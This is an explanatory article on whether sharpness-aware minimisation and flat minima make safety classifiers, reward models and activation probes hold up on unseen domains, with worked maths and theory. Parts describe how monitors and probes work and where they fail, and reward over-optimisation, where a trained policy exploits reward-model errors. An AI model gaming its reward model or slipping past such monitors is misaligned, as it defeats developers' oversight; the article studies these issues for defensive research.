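# Sharpness-aware minimisation and flat minima: do they help reward models and safety classifiers on unseen domains?

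## What are safety classifiers, reward models and monitors, and what is distribution shift?

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a method for training neural networks. Ordinary training adjusts the numbers inside a network until its average error on the training examples is low. SAM also tries to keep the error low after a small change to those numbers, chosen to raise the error roughly as much as possible. Researchers call a solution with this property a flat minimum, and they hope that flat minima also do better on data unlike the training data. That would be useful in AI safety, because developers rely on safety classifiers, reward models and monitors to judge what language models read and write, and this material keeps changing.

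### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier, or guard model, labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. Developers usually make one by training an existing language model further on labelled conversations. The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, used more than 1.19 million examples, labelled partly by people and partly by a vote among other language models.

The classifier in *Shieldstral* (2026) answers a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it promotes violence. The network outputs one number for "yes" and one for "no". The probability of "yes" is the exponential of the "yes" number divided by the sum of both exponentials, and the system flags the text when that probability exceeds 0.5.

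The usual measure of error in training is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. It is much larger for confident mistakes than for hesitant ones. Suppose the two numbers are 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The probability of "yes" is then e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. If the correct label is "yes", the loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. If the correct label is "no", which has a probability of only 0.12, the loss is about 2.13.

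### Reward models

A reward model gives an output a score instead of a label. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes using a user's feedback to learn what they want, then training an agent to earn high scores from the learned reward. For language models, the reward model is often a language model with a small added component that outputs a single number (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*). Developers use the scores to pick the best of several responses, filter training data, or train another model with reinforcement learning.

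The training data are preference pairs. For a prompt x, a person or an AI system compares two responses and marks one as better (y⁺) and the other as worse (y⁻). Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the standard objective, the Bradley-Terry loss:

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. σ of the score difference is the model's probability that y⁺ is the better response. If the preferred response scores 2.0 and the other 0.5, the difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82 and the loss is about 0.20. Swapping the two scores raises the loss to about 1.70. Adding ten to both leaves the loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the difference, so a single score means little on its own.

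### Monitors and probes

A monitor is any system that flags unsafe behaviour by a deployed model. A safety classifier becomes a monitor when a developer runs it on live traffic, but running a second large model on every request takes a lot of compute. A probe needs much less because it is a small classifier that takes as input the monitored language model's activations, which are the numbers the model already computes internally as it processes text.

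*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes the simplest kind of probe. A researcher picks a layer of the model, records its activations for each labelled prompt (4,096 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B), and fits a linear classifier to them. The classifier multiplies each activation by its own weight, sums the results and adds a constant to get the score, w · x + b. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained more elaborate probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, again by minimising cross-entropy. Their selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. The probe can also classify the clear cases itself and pass the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent in one configuration, to the language model.

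### Weights, gradients and the loss surface

All these models are trained in the same way. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the network, a few thousand for a linear probe and about three billion for Shieldstral. The training loss is the average loss over the training examples. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An optimiser is the rule for using gradients to change the weights, and the simplest one moves each weight a small step in the direction opposite to its gradient.

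For a probe with a single weight w and one unsafe example whose activation is 1, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 0 the loss is 0.69 and the gradient is −0.5, so raising w lowers the loss. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 moves w to 0.5 and reduces the loss to 0.47. Real training takes thousands of these steps, each updating all the weights at once.

If a model has only two weights, we can draw its loss as a landscape, called the loss surface, where the weights are the map coordinates and the loss is the height. Training moves the weights downhill. The same definition applies to a model with three billion weights, although we can't draw its surface. In both cases, one low point may lie in a narrow ravine and another on a broad valley floor.

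A large network typically has many minima with almost the same training loss, and it may behave differently on new inputs depending on which one training reaches. Even probes depend on their starting weights. Kramár and colleagues trained the same probe designs repeatedly from different random starting weights and found that the results varied a good deal, especially for non-linear probes, so the training examples alone did not determine which solution a run reached. They could pick out runs that did better on both validation and test data.

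### Training, validation and test distributions

A distribution describes which examples occur, with their labels, and how often. Developers use examples from the training distribution to set the model's weights and examples from a validation distribution to make choices such as the flagging threshold or the step size. They reserve the test distribution for measuring the finished model. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that minimising average training loss, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or simply "ordinary training", can work well when the joint distribution of inputs and labels is the same in training and test. If the two distributions differ, the test is out-of-distribution (OOD), and ordinary training may fail badly. A domain is one source of data with its own distribution, such as a single dataset, language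 or type of attack.

For the Gemini probes, for example, Kramár and colleagues put short attacks in the training, validation and test sets, but multi-turn attacks only in training and test. Attacks inside long documents, known jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards) and automatically generated attacks appear only in the test set. No prompt appears in more than one set. They made the validation data differ from the test data so that nobody tunes the threshold to the test distribution.

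Test results are themselves noisy. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calculates that about 2,500 test examples reduce the standard deviation of a measured error rate to one percentage point, and that about 10,000 are needed for 95 per cent confidence that the measured rate is within one point of the true rate. Those figures assume that the researcher uses the test set only once. If the researcher tries a new method because of how the last one scored, information from the test set has influenced that choice, and later scores on the same set are less reliable. Both problems matter when the difference between two optimisers is a point or two.

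### Three ways for the data to shift

The mildest kind of distribution shift is covariate shift, in which the inputs are new but the definition of harm stays the same. A request for attack code is just as harmful on page forty of a pasted document as it is alone, but a probe fitted to short prompts can miss it. Suppose a probe scores each token (a word or piece of a word), averages the scores and flags anything above zero. If a prompt has fifty attack tokens that score +4 and fifty harmless ones that score −1, the average is +1.5 and the probe flags it. If the same fifty attack tokens are in a document of 10,000 tokens and the rest score −1, the average is about −0.98 and the probe doesn't flag it. One of the remedies that Kramár and colleagues developed uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, which changes the probe's design but not the optimiser.

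A different failure comes from spurious cues, which are features that go along with harm in the training data without making anything harmful. Tsatsos uses test prompts that pair "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?". A classifier that relies on the word "kill" does well where violent words mark violent requests, but fails when programmers use the word harmlessly. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of benign prompts that only sounded harmful. The usual countermeasure is more data. The Qwen Team, for example, wrote matched prompts such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the shared phrasing could not predict the label.

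Models learn such cues because they help predict the outcome in the training data. In a toy example from Yu and colleagues, the outcome equals a true cause plus noise of variance E², and a by-product equals the outcome plus noise of variance 1. A linear predictor fitted to both features gives the by-product a weight of E²/(E² + 1). That weight is one half when E = 1 and nine tenths when E = 3, which leaves one tenth for the true cause. These weights are the best possible for the environment in which they were fitted. They are wrong for an environment with a different E, and more so for one where the by-product is no longer linked to the outcome.

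Labelling shift is a change in the definition of "safe", so that the same text counts as safe in one place and unsafe in another. *Shieldstral* gives the example of content that suits a cybersecurity research tool but could do serious harm on a mental-health platform. Datasets can also label the same text differently. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel deliberately difficult prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset, and the new labels matched the old ones on only 72 per cent. Sometimes the label applies to the whole exchange rather than the prompt alone. An exchange can be safe if the harmful prompt is refused, and *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports that when its fine-tuned classifiers were given only the prompt, more than half of the exchanges they blocked were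 safe.

The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning calls this concept shift. It uses the easily confused term "label shift" for a change in how common each class is, such as a platform where one request in ten thousand is harmful instead of one in two. The chapter explains that a changed definition is hard to deal with because the inputs can look the same as before. If every cat were called a "dog" overnight and every dog a "cat", nothing in the pictures or the old labels would reveal the switch. The classifier therefore needs new labels, and in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety*, further training under the new definition improved every classifier.

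When a guard model trained on one dataset scores badly on another, all these causes usually contribute to the drop, and a single accuracy figure cannot separate them. A training method might reduce the part that comes from unfamiliar inputs, but it cannot reduce the part that comes from differences in how the two datasets define harm.

### Reward over-optimisation

Using a reward model in training also causes distribution shift. Training changes the policy, the model being optimised against the reward model, in whatever direction raises its score. This makes the policy's outputs less like those in the preference data. Among these unfamiliar outputs, training favours the ones that the reward model overrates, whereas an ordinary classifier encounters inputs it misjudges only by chance.

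Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of reward over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the human and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold score rose at first, then fell as over-optimisation set in. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. When they sampled n responses and kept the one the proxy scored highest, the gold score followed d(α − βd). Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from their starting values, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and beyond d = α/β it is lower than with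 no optimisation at all.

Simple noise does not explain the fall in the true score. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent, well-behaved noise of the same variance, selecting high scorers would on average raise the true score by half the apparent gain, and optimising harder would still raise it a little. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise is less well behaved or that some other mechanism is involved. Errors that grow as the policy moves away from the training data would be consistent with the fall.

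In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the achievable gain from reward optimisation grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. When the data are the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the achievable gain by a factor of only about 1.4. This bound holds for any way of fitting the reward model, including any choice of optimiser, but the proof assumes that the quality of each response is independent of every other, so a comparison between two responses carries no information about a third. Real reward models do generalise from one response to similar ones, and how well they do so may depend on which minimum of the loss surface training finds.

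Most of the remedies so far need new labels, new examples or a new design. A different optimiser needs only some extra computation. Yu and colleagues list flatness among the properties that researchers study as possible foundations of OOD performance. Can changing only the optimiser make safety classifiers, reward models and monitors perform better under distribution shift?

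## How does sharpness-aware minimisation work?

SAM changes where the optimiser computes its gradient. Before each downhill step, the optimiser moves the weights a short distance uphill and computes a second gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and uses the second gradient for the downhill step. The network, the data and the loss can stay the same.

### Where the idea came from

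Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed searching for flat minima in 1995, and in 1997 they published perhaps the first method that penalised sharpness. They drew on minimum description length, the principle that a good model has a short description. If the loss barely changes when a weight changes, we need fewer digits to record that weight.

Nitish Shirish Keskar and colleagues revived the idea in 2016 while studying batch size, the number of examples that the optimiser averages over for each gradient. According to *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022), they found that larger batches correlated with sharper minima and larger errors on new data. This didn't give anyone a practical way to train flatter networks, and the sharpness measures available at the time were hard to compute and even harder to use as a training target. *Sharpness-Aware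 Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to train for flatness that needs only two gradients per step.

### The objective and the algorithm

Write w for all the network's weights, L(w) for the training loss and ε for a change to the weights. SAM's objective is:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

Here ‖ε‖ is the length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and ρ is the perturbation radius. The inner part is the highest loss within distance ρ of w, and training adjusts the weights to make this worst nearby loss low. The worst nearby loss is the sum of L(w) and the sharpness, which is max L(w + ε) − L(w), so minimising it favours weights with both low loss and low sharpness. Foret and colleagues also add a standard penalty on large weights.

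Nobody can search every direction around a point in a space with billions of dimensions, so SAM relies on two approximations. The first treats the loss surface near w as a flat slope:

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ε · ∇L(w)

On a flat slope the worst direction is straight uphill, along the gradient ∇L(w). The worst change of length ρ is therefore

ε = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

The second approximation concerns the gradient of L(w + ε). Since ε itself depends on w, the chain rule gives two terms: the gradient at the perturbed point, and a correction for how ε shifts as w shifts. The correction involves second derivatives of the loss. Foret and colleagues drop it to save computation, which leaves this procedure:

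```
repeat until training ends:
    draw a batch of training examples
    g1 = gradient of the batch loss at w
    e  = rho * g1 / length(g1)
    g2 = gradient of the batch loss at w + e
    w  = w - learning_rate * g2
```

The last line starts from w rather than w + e, so the uphill move is temporary. A more complex optimiser such as Adam can also use g2 in place of the ordinary gradient.

### One step by hand

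As an example, the loss L = ½(10a² + b²) has two weights, a and b, and curves ten times as strongly in the a direction as in the b direction. Its gradient is (10a, b), which equals (1, 1) at the point (0.1, 1), so ordinary gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount there.

With ρ = 0.1, SAM divides this gradient by its length, about 1.41, and multiplies by 0.1. That gives ε ≈ (0.07, 0.07) and a perturbed point of about (0.17, 1.07), where the gradient is about (1.71, 1.07). With a learning rate of 0.05, the ordinary step ends at (0.05, 0.95) and the SAM step at about (0.015, 0.946). The second weight is almost the same after either step, but SAM moves the first much closer to the minimum along the steep direction.

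This happens because the gradient changes fastest where the surface curves most. Raising a by 0.07 adds 0.7 to its gradient, while the same change in b adds only 0.07. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) derives the general pattern for a classifier with fixed features. Along a direction with curvature λ, the ordinary push is proportional to λ, and SAM adds a second push proportional to λ².

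The example also shows how rough the approximations are. The loss at the perturbed point is 0.719, and the true worst loss within the circle is about 0.725, so the first approximation adds little error. The second drops a correction of about (0.22, −0.02). Including it would have made the gradient (1.93, 1.05), which is even larger along the steep direction.

Foret and colleagues checked both shortcuts on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. Putting the correction back made the test error worse, for reasons they could not explain. Searching harder for the worst point, with five uphill steps instead of one, left the test error at 2.77 per cent. The direction matters, because random changes of the same length did less well than uphill ones.

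### From single steps to flatter minima

The valley above has only one minimum, so it can't show why SAM would end at one minimum rather than another. Si and Yun (2023), in *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima*, plot a loss with many minima, (xy − 1)², which is zero wherever xy = 1. The curvature across this line of minima is 2(x² + y²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and 8.5 at (2, ½). Gradient descent stops close to where it first meets the line, but SAM keeps moving along it towards (1, 1), the flattest point.

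Wen and colleagues analysed this drift mathematically, for small ρ, small learning rates and minima that form a connected surface. They found that "sharpness" covers several quantities, and that each one favours different minima. If SAM computes each gradient on the whole training set, it reduces the curvature in the single steepest direction. If it uses one example at a time, it reduces the total curvature over all directions. They also found that exactly minimising the loss at the uphill point, with nothing dropped, would favour minima where the smallest non-zero curvature is low, which puts no limit on the steep directions. So dropping the correction seems to help as well as save time, and this may partly explain why Foret and colleagues got worse results when they restored it.

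SAM finds flatter solutions in real networks. Foret and colleagues trained the same image classifier with and without SAM, and the largest curvature at the end of training was about 1 with SAM and about 24 without it.

### Cost, radius and batch splitting

Each SAM step computes two gradients, one after the other, so training takes nearly twice as long. A fair comparison has to give ordinary training the same amount of time. Foret and colleagues allowed ordinary training up to twice as many epochs (passes through the data) and reported the better of the two scores.

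Memory can be the tighter limit for language models, because SAM has to store a perturbation as large as the model. Luo and colleagues tried full SAM on Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, using two A100 graphics processors that each held a complete copy of the model. The perturbation needed more than 10 gigabytes of extra memory, and the run failed even with a batch size of one.

The radius ρ is the only new setting. Foret and colleagues tried six values from 0.01 to 0.5, using a tenth of the training set for validation, and recommend 0.05 as a default. A step of length 0.05, spread evenly over the three billion weights of a model like Shieldstral, moves each weight by only about one millionth. The choice of ρ can still matter a great deal. When Foret and colleagues randomly changed 60 per cent of the training labels in one test, the validation error was 47 per cent at ρ =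 0.05, 9 per cent at 0.1 and 80 per cent at 0.5.

Foret and colleagues also describe a less visible setting, m, which is the number of examples that share one perturbation. When several processors train a model together, each can compute its own perturbation from its part of the batch. The associated measure, m-sharpness, averages the worst-case increase in loss over these groups of m examples.

The number of examples that share a perturbation can change the sharpness a lot. Suppose one example has the loss ½(w − 1)² and another has ½(w + 1)². At w = 0 their gradients are −1 and +1, which cancel. With a shared perturbation and ρ = 0.1, the average loss can rise from 0.5 to only 0.505, a sharpness of 0.005. If each example has its own perturbation, each loss can rise to 0.605, and the sharpness is 0.105.

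Foret and colleagues found that smaller values of m tended to give better test results in experiments with a small image network. Two laboratories can therefore use the same ρ and batch size but run different methods if one splits the batch over more processors.

### Variants

Adaptive SAM (ASAM) addresses a flaw in how SAM measures distance. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 3 and dividing the next layer's by 3 changes the sharpness without changing any output. For example, the loss ½(uv − 2)² depends only on the product uv, which is the same at (1, 1) and (3, ⅓). But with ρ = 0.1, SAM's uphill step raises the loss by about 0.15 at the first point and 0.35 at the second.

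Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, solve this by letting large weights move further than small ones. Their perturbation is

ε = ρ T²∇L / ‖T∇L‖

where T is a diagonal matrix that contains the absolute value of each weight. In the example, the loss now rises by 0.15 at both points. The usual implementation treats bias terms (the constants that a network adds) differently and lets them move as they would in plain SAM. ASAM still needs two gradients per step.

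*Fisher SAM* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2022) measures distance by the effect on the model's predictions. It replaces SAM's ball with an ellipsoid based on the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly each small change in the weights alters the output probabilities. Weights that hardly affect the predictions can therefore move a long way. Kim, Li and colleagues argue that stretching the neighbourhood according to weight size, as ASAM does, could distort it, since a large weight isn't necessarily unimportant.

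*Monge SAM* (2025) points out that FisherSAM works only for models that output probabilities, and that its full matrix grows with the square of the number of weights. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Schapiro and Zhao, 2024) explains that in practice programmers keep only a rough diagonal version of the matrix, computed from squared gradients.

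Other variants aim to reduce the amount of computation. LookSAM computes the second gradient only once every few steps. It saves the part of that gradient at right angles to the ordinary one, which carries the information that the ordinary gradient lacks, and adds a rescaled copy to the ordinary gradient in the steps between. Computing the second gradient every fifth step adds 20 per cent more gradient computations to ordinary training, instead of 100 per cent. But the saved part becomes less accurate as the weights move away from where LookSAM computed it.

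Output-layer-only SAM, which Luo and colleagues call logits-SAM and apply to preference training, perturbs only the final layer. It computes the perturbation from that layer's inputs and weights, so it needs only one full pass through the network. It then updates all the weights, using the loss with the final layer perturbed. The final layer holds 4.6 per cent of the trainable weights in Pythia-2.8B and 1.8 per cent in the larger Mistral-7B. The method added only 2 to 3 per cent to Pythia's training time.

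The suitable radius, ρ, is much smaller here than in full SAM. Luo and colleagues suggest starting at 0.00001 or 0.0001, so values from papers on full SAM are not a useful guide. For a linear probe, the final layer is the whole classifier, so the two methods are the same.

### Weight averaging

Another route to flat solutions leaves the individual training steps alone. In stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which Pavel Izmailov and colleagues introduced in 2018, the optimiser trains as usual until the loss is low and then keeps moving around the low region. The program saves the weights at intervals and takes their average:

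w_average = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K) / K

Suppose the loss for a single weight is zero between −1 and 1 and rises steeply outside that range. Checkpoints at −0.9 and 0.9 both have zero loss, but moving either one 0.2 further from zero raises its loss sharply. Their average is 0, where a move of 0.2 in either direction leaves the loss at zero. Foret and colleagues cite stochastic weight averaging (SWA) as evidence that averaging can yield flatter minima that also do better on new data. SWA needs no second gradient, only memory for a running average of the weights. SWAD, a version that averages weights more often, is a standard method in tests on unseen domains.

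Averaging checkpoints works only if the loss stays low between them. With the loss (xy − 1)², the points (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), has a loss of about 0.32. For this reason, people usually average checkpoints from a single run, or from several runs that started from the same pretrained weights.

### Practical SAM need not reach a minimum

Most users keep ρ fixed throughout training and rescale the uphill step to that length, so the step doesn't shrink as the weights approach a minimum. *Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Adly and Le, 2026) gives the simplest case, the loss ½x² with a learning rate of 1. Gradient descent goes from x = 2 to the minimum at 0 in one step. SAM with ρ = 0.1 computes its gradient at 2.1 and lands on −0.1. It then computes the gradient at −0.2, lands on 0.1, and alternates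 between 0.1 and −0.1 forever.

In this case, lowering the learning rate to 0.1 shrinks the bounce from 0.1 to about 0.005. Si and Yun prove that SAM approaches the minimum of a smooth bowl-shaped loss if it computes every gradient on the whole training set and uses a suitably small learning rate.

However, they also show that SAM can settle away from a minimum. One counterexample is a sine wave whose dips are 1.2ρ apart. If the current weight is slightly to one side of a dip, the uphill step carries it over the next crest and down the far side. The gradient there has the opposite sign to the gradient at the current weight, so the update moves the weight uphill. SAM stops 0.2ρ from the bottom of the dip, where the perturbed point is at the bottom of the neighbouring one.

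In practice, SAM computes both of its gradients on the same random examples. Si and Yun construct convex (bowl-shaped) losses on which this version of SAM gets stuck before reaching the minimum. For the more strongly curved losses, the remaining gap in loss is of order ρ². For general convex losses, they can make the gap arbitrarily large. They designed these worst cases by hand, so the results don't show how far from a minimum SAM leaves a real classifier.

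Adly and Le remove the problem by shrinking the perturbation in proportion to the gradient once the gradient is small. On the Rosenbrock function, a standard test for optimisers, one clipped version of SAM reached the target accuracy after about 174,000 gradient computations, while plain SAM had not reached it after 800,000. Their method needs an upper bound on the curvature of the loss, which is rarely known for a large network.

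Letting the uphill step shrink near a minimum may make SAM worse at finding flat minima. On the loss (xy − 1)², Si and Yun show that SAM without rescaling, whose step shrinks in this way, stops close to the first minimum it reaches, much as gradient descent does. The fixed-length step that prevents SAM from settling also keeps it moving towards flatter points. Adly and Le do not claim that their clipped version finds flatter solutions.

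Some proofs cover only the version of SAM without rescaling. Behdin and Mazumder (2023) omit the rescaling in *On Statistical Properties of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, citing earlier work that found its effect negligible. Si and Yun's results suggest that conclusions about one version may not hold for the other.

### Three meanings of "flat"

Researchers use "flat" for three different properties, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. SAM concerns one of them, which is how much the training loss rises when the model's weights change.

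A second property is how much a model's output changes when its input changes. A reward model is flat in this sense if small edits to a response barely change its score. *Navigating Potholes with Geometry-Aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) distinguishes methods that target robustness to changed inputs from sharpness-aware methods, which deal with changes in the weights.

A reward model's sensitivity to its weights can differ greatly from its sensitivity to its input. Suppose a model has one weight and its score is w × x, with w = 10 and x = 0.1. Adding 0.01 to the weight raises the score by 0.001, but adding 0.01 to the input raises it by 0.1, a hundred times as much.

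The third property belongs to the policy that reinforcement learning trains. *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) defines a maximum as flat if the policy's expected total reward stays the same when its weights move by up to a given distance. Lee and Yoon combined SAM with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, so that training raises the lowest expected reward near the policy's current weights.

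In a simple navigation task, the ordinary policy took the shortest path through a narrow gap between two obstacles, while the SAM policy kept a safer distance from them. Lee and Yoon also link flatness to robustness against small errors in the policy's actions. As stated, their proposition puts an upper limit on how large an error the policy can tolerate, so it doesn't guarantee a minimum level of robustness.

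In their experiments, the reward came from the simulator rather than from a learned model that could be wrong. A policy trained with a learned reward model may reach a very flat maximum of a score that is too high for bad behaviour.

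## Why might a flat minimum help on an unseen domain?

A classifier's loss is an average over a domain's examples, so each domain has its own loss surface. A deployed classifier's weights stay fixed when the domain changes. If the new domain's surface is shifted slightly sideways, the loss at those weights can rise well above its minimum if training ended in a sharp minimum, but it stays near the minimum if training ended in a flat one.

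Suppose the training loss for a single weight is ½λw², where λ is the curvature, and training ends at w = 0. If the loss on the new domain has the same shape but its minimum is at w = 0.1, the loss at w = 0 rises to ½λ × 0.1². The largest curvatures that Foret and colleagues measured were λ = 24 without SAM and λ = 1 with it, which would give losses of 0.12 and 0.005.

Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, credit this argument to Izmailov and colleagues, who applied it to ordinary test sets. Cha and colleagues conjecture that flat minima have a larger advantage on an unseen domain, because the loss surface changes more between domains than between two samples from the same domain.

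New data can also change the loss surface in ways that make flatness irrelevant. If the surface tilts, so that the new loss is ½λw² + gw, the loss at w = 0 is still zero for every λ. If the new examples are harder and add 0.3 to the loss everywhere, the loss rises by 0.3 at both the sharp and the flat solution. The argument for flat minima therefore depends on how much of the change is a sideways shift of the surface.

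### When new data act like new weights

In one case the match between new data and new weights is exact. The first layer of a network multiplies each input x by a matrix of weights W. Suppose the new domain changes every input in the same linear way, from x to x + Ax. Then

W(x + Ax) = (W + WA)x

so the network's outputs on the new inputs equal those of a network with first-layer weights W + WA on the old inputs. If the labels stay the same, the losses are equal too. Making every photograph 5 per cent brighter, for example, has the same effect as making the first-layer weights 5 per cent larger. If those weights have a total length of 10, this is a move of length 0.5, ten times SAM's default radius. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) relies on a similar translation, from differences between datasets to weight changes that scale with the weights themselves. Adaptive sharpness seems a better fit for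 such changes than a ball of fixed radius.

Most domains differ in less orderly ways, but two papers claim a general equivalence between shifts in the data and changes in the model's weights. *Exploring Flat Minima for Domain Generalization with Large Learning Rates* (2023) treats any shift between two datasets as a change to the weights near the minimum, plus a constant. It concludes that a solution that withstands any weight change also withstands domain shift. *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from a first-order approximation, in which the average loss on altered data equals the average loss on the original data with some altered set of weights.

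A network with millions of weights can be altered in many ways that raise its average loss by a given amount, so altered weights that match the loss on a new domain are easy to find. But flatness only protects against short moves, and the equivalence doesn't guarantee that the move is short. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so a move of length v raises the loss by about ½λv², where λ is the curvature along the move. If a new domain raises the loss by 0.1, the matching move has length 0.09 where the curvature is 24 and 0.45 where it is 1. The new domain could therefore hurt both solutions equally, with a longer matching move at the flat one. The argument works only if a given domain corresponds to moves of similar length at both solutions. This is true of the brighter photographs if the two networks have first layers of the same size, but nobody has shown it for domains in general.

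*Understanding Flatness in Generative Models* (2025) starts from a weight change and constructs a shifted data distribution that has the same effect on the loss. A flat model's loss therefore rises little on some shifted distributions, but the domain a developer cares about may not be one of them.

*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) links flatness to performance on new data, but its theory assumes that labels stay constant close to each input. Safety data often break this assumption. For example, changing "kill a process" to "kill a person" replaces one word and reverses the label.

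For a flat minimum to help, the new inputs also have to be near the old ones. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) studies data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Copies that densely fill the neighbourhood of an image correspond to broad flat regions of the weights and give tighter bounds under distribution shift. Sparse copies leave gaps near the image and give little protection against the shift.

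### A bound on the loss in a new domain

Cha and colleagues turned the intuition into a theorem. It applies to a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, every set of weights w satisfies

L_new(w) < [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_train(w + ε) ] + ½D + C

The part in brackets is the perturbed training loss, which is SAM's objective. Training can lower only this part, because no other part depends on w.

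½D is the average distance between the new domain and each training domain. The distance between two domains is the largest difference in the probability of any event, such as "the prompt is in Polish", between them. ½D is 0 if all the domains are identical and 1 if the new domain has nothing in common with any training domain.

C is a confidence term, which allows for the luck of the training sample:

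C = max over k of √[ (v_k ln(m/v_k) + ln(N/δ)) / m ]

Here m is the number of training examples. The proof covers the space of possible weights with N small balls. With d weights, N is about (diameter/ρ)^d, where the diameter is the width of the whole space. The VC dimension of ball k, written v_k, is the largest number of examples that the networks in that ball can label in every possible way.

The proof uses flatness only in its first step, which goes from the training examples to the whole training domain. Any w lies in one of the balls, and every point in that ball is within ρ of w. The perturbed training loss is therefore at least as high as the training loss at the ball's worst point, and C covers the difference between the training examples and the domain. The proof then adds ½D to go from the training domain to the new one.

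Other theory supports that same-domain part. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to weights drawn at random from a distribution, instead of to a single set of weights. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains that this distribution can be wide around a flat minimum while its average loss stays low, which tightens the bound. The review still calls the relation between flatness and generalisation "subtle". In *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026), Peng, Zhang and colleagues found that earlier information-theoretic bounds didn't capture the benefit of flatness. Their own bound is numerically much tighter, and it improves when the loss has low curvature in the directions in which the final weights vary most. These results concern new data from the training distribution, so they don't address the gap between domains.

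### How much the bound guarantees

The theorem guarantees little for a real network, partly because its bound includes ½D, which no choice of weights can reduce. If 60 per cent of the new prompts are in a language that never occurs in training, ½D is at least 0.6. If the domains don't overlap at all, as with photographs and sketches, ½D alone is 1. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound then holds for every model, flat or sharp.

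Averaging over training domains can make the distance unnecessarily large. Suppose two training domains don't overlap, and the "new" domain is an even mixture of them. The pooled training data match the new domain perfectly, but each training domain differs from it by 0.5, so ½D is 0.5.

The theorem also assumes that one labelling function gives the correct label in every domain, which rules out labelling shift. Cha and colleagues assume this for simplicity and say a separate term for labelling differences would be easy to add, but flatness wouldn't reduce that term either. On the WildGuardMix prompts whose labels Ferrao and colleagues rechecked, a classifier that reproduced the old labels perfectly would get 28 per cent wrong under the new ones, however flat its minimum.

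The confidence term is the largest problem. Cha and colleagues used ResNet-50, an image network with about 23 million weights, and one of their datasets has about 10,000 images. Suppose ln(diameter/ρ) = 1, which is generous, since it makes the whole space of weights only 2.7 times as wide as the perturbation radius. Then ln N is about 23 million. Even if we ignore v_k and δ,

C ≈ √(23,000,000 / 10,000) ≈ 48

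for a loss that cannot exceed 1. The version that Cha and colleagues prove in their appendix divides by 2m instead of m, which gives about 34. To bring C down to 0.1 with the first formula would take 2.3 billion images. On the same assumptions, a guard model with three billion weights and 1.19 million training examples has a C of about 50. A linear probe with 4,096 weights and 10,000 examples does far better, at 0.64, but that is still more than most error rates.

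Flatness has only a small effect on the total. Near a minimum, the perturbed training loss exceeds the ordinary loss by about ½λρ², where λ is the curvature and ρ is the size of the perturbation. At ρ = 0.05, lowering the curvature from 24 to 1 reduces this gap by about 0.03.

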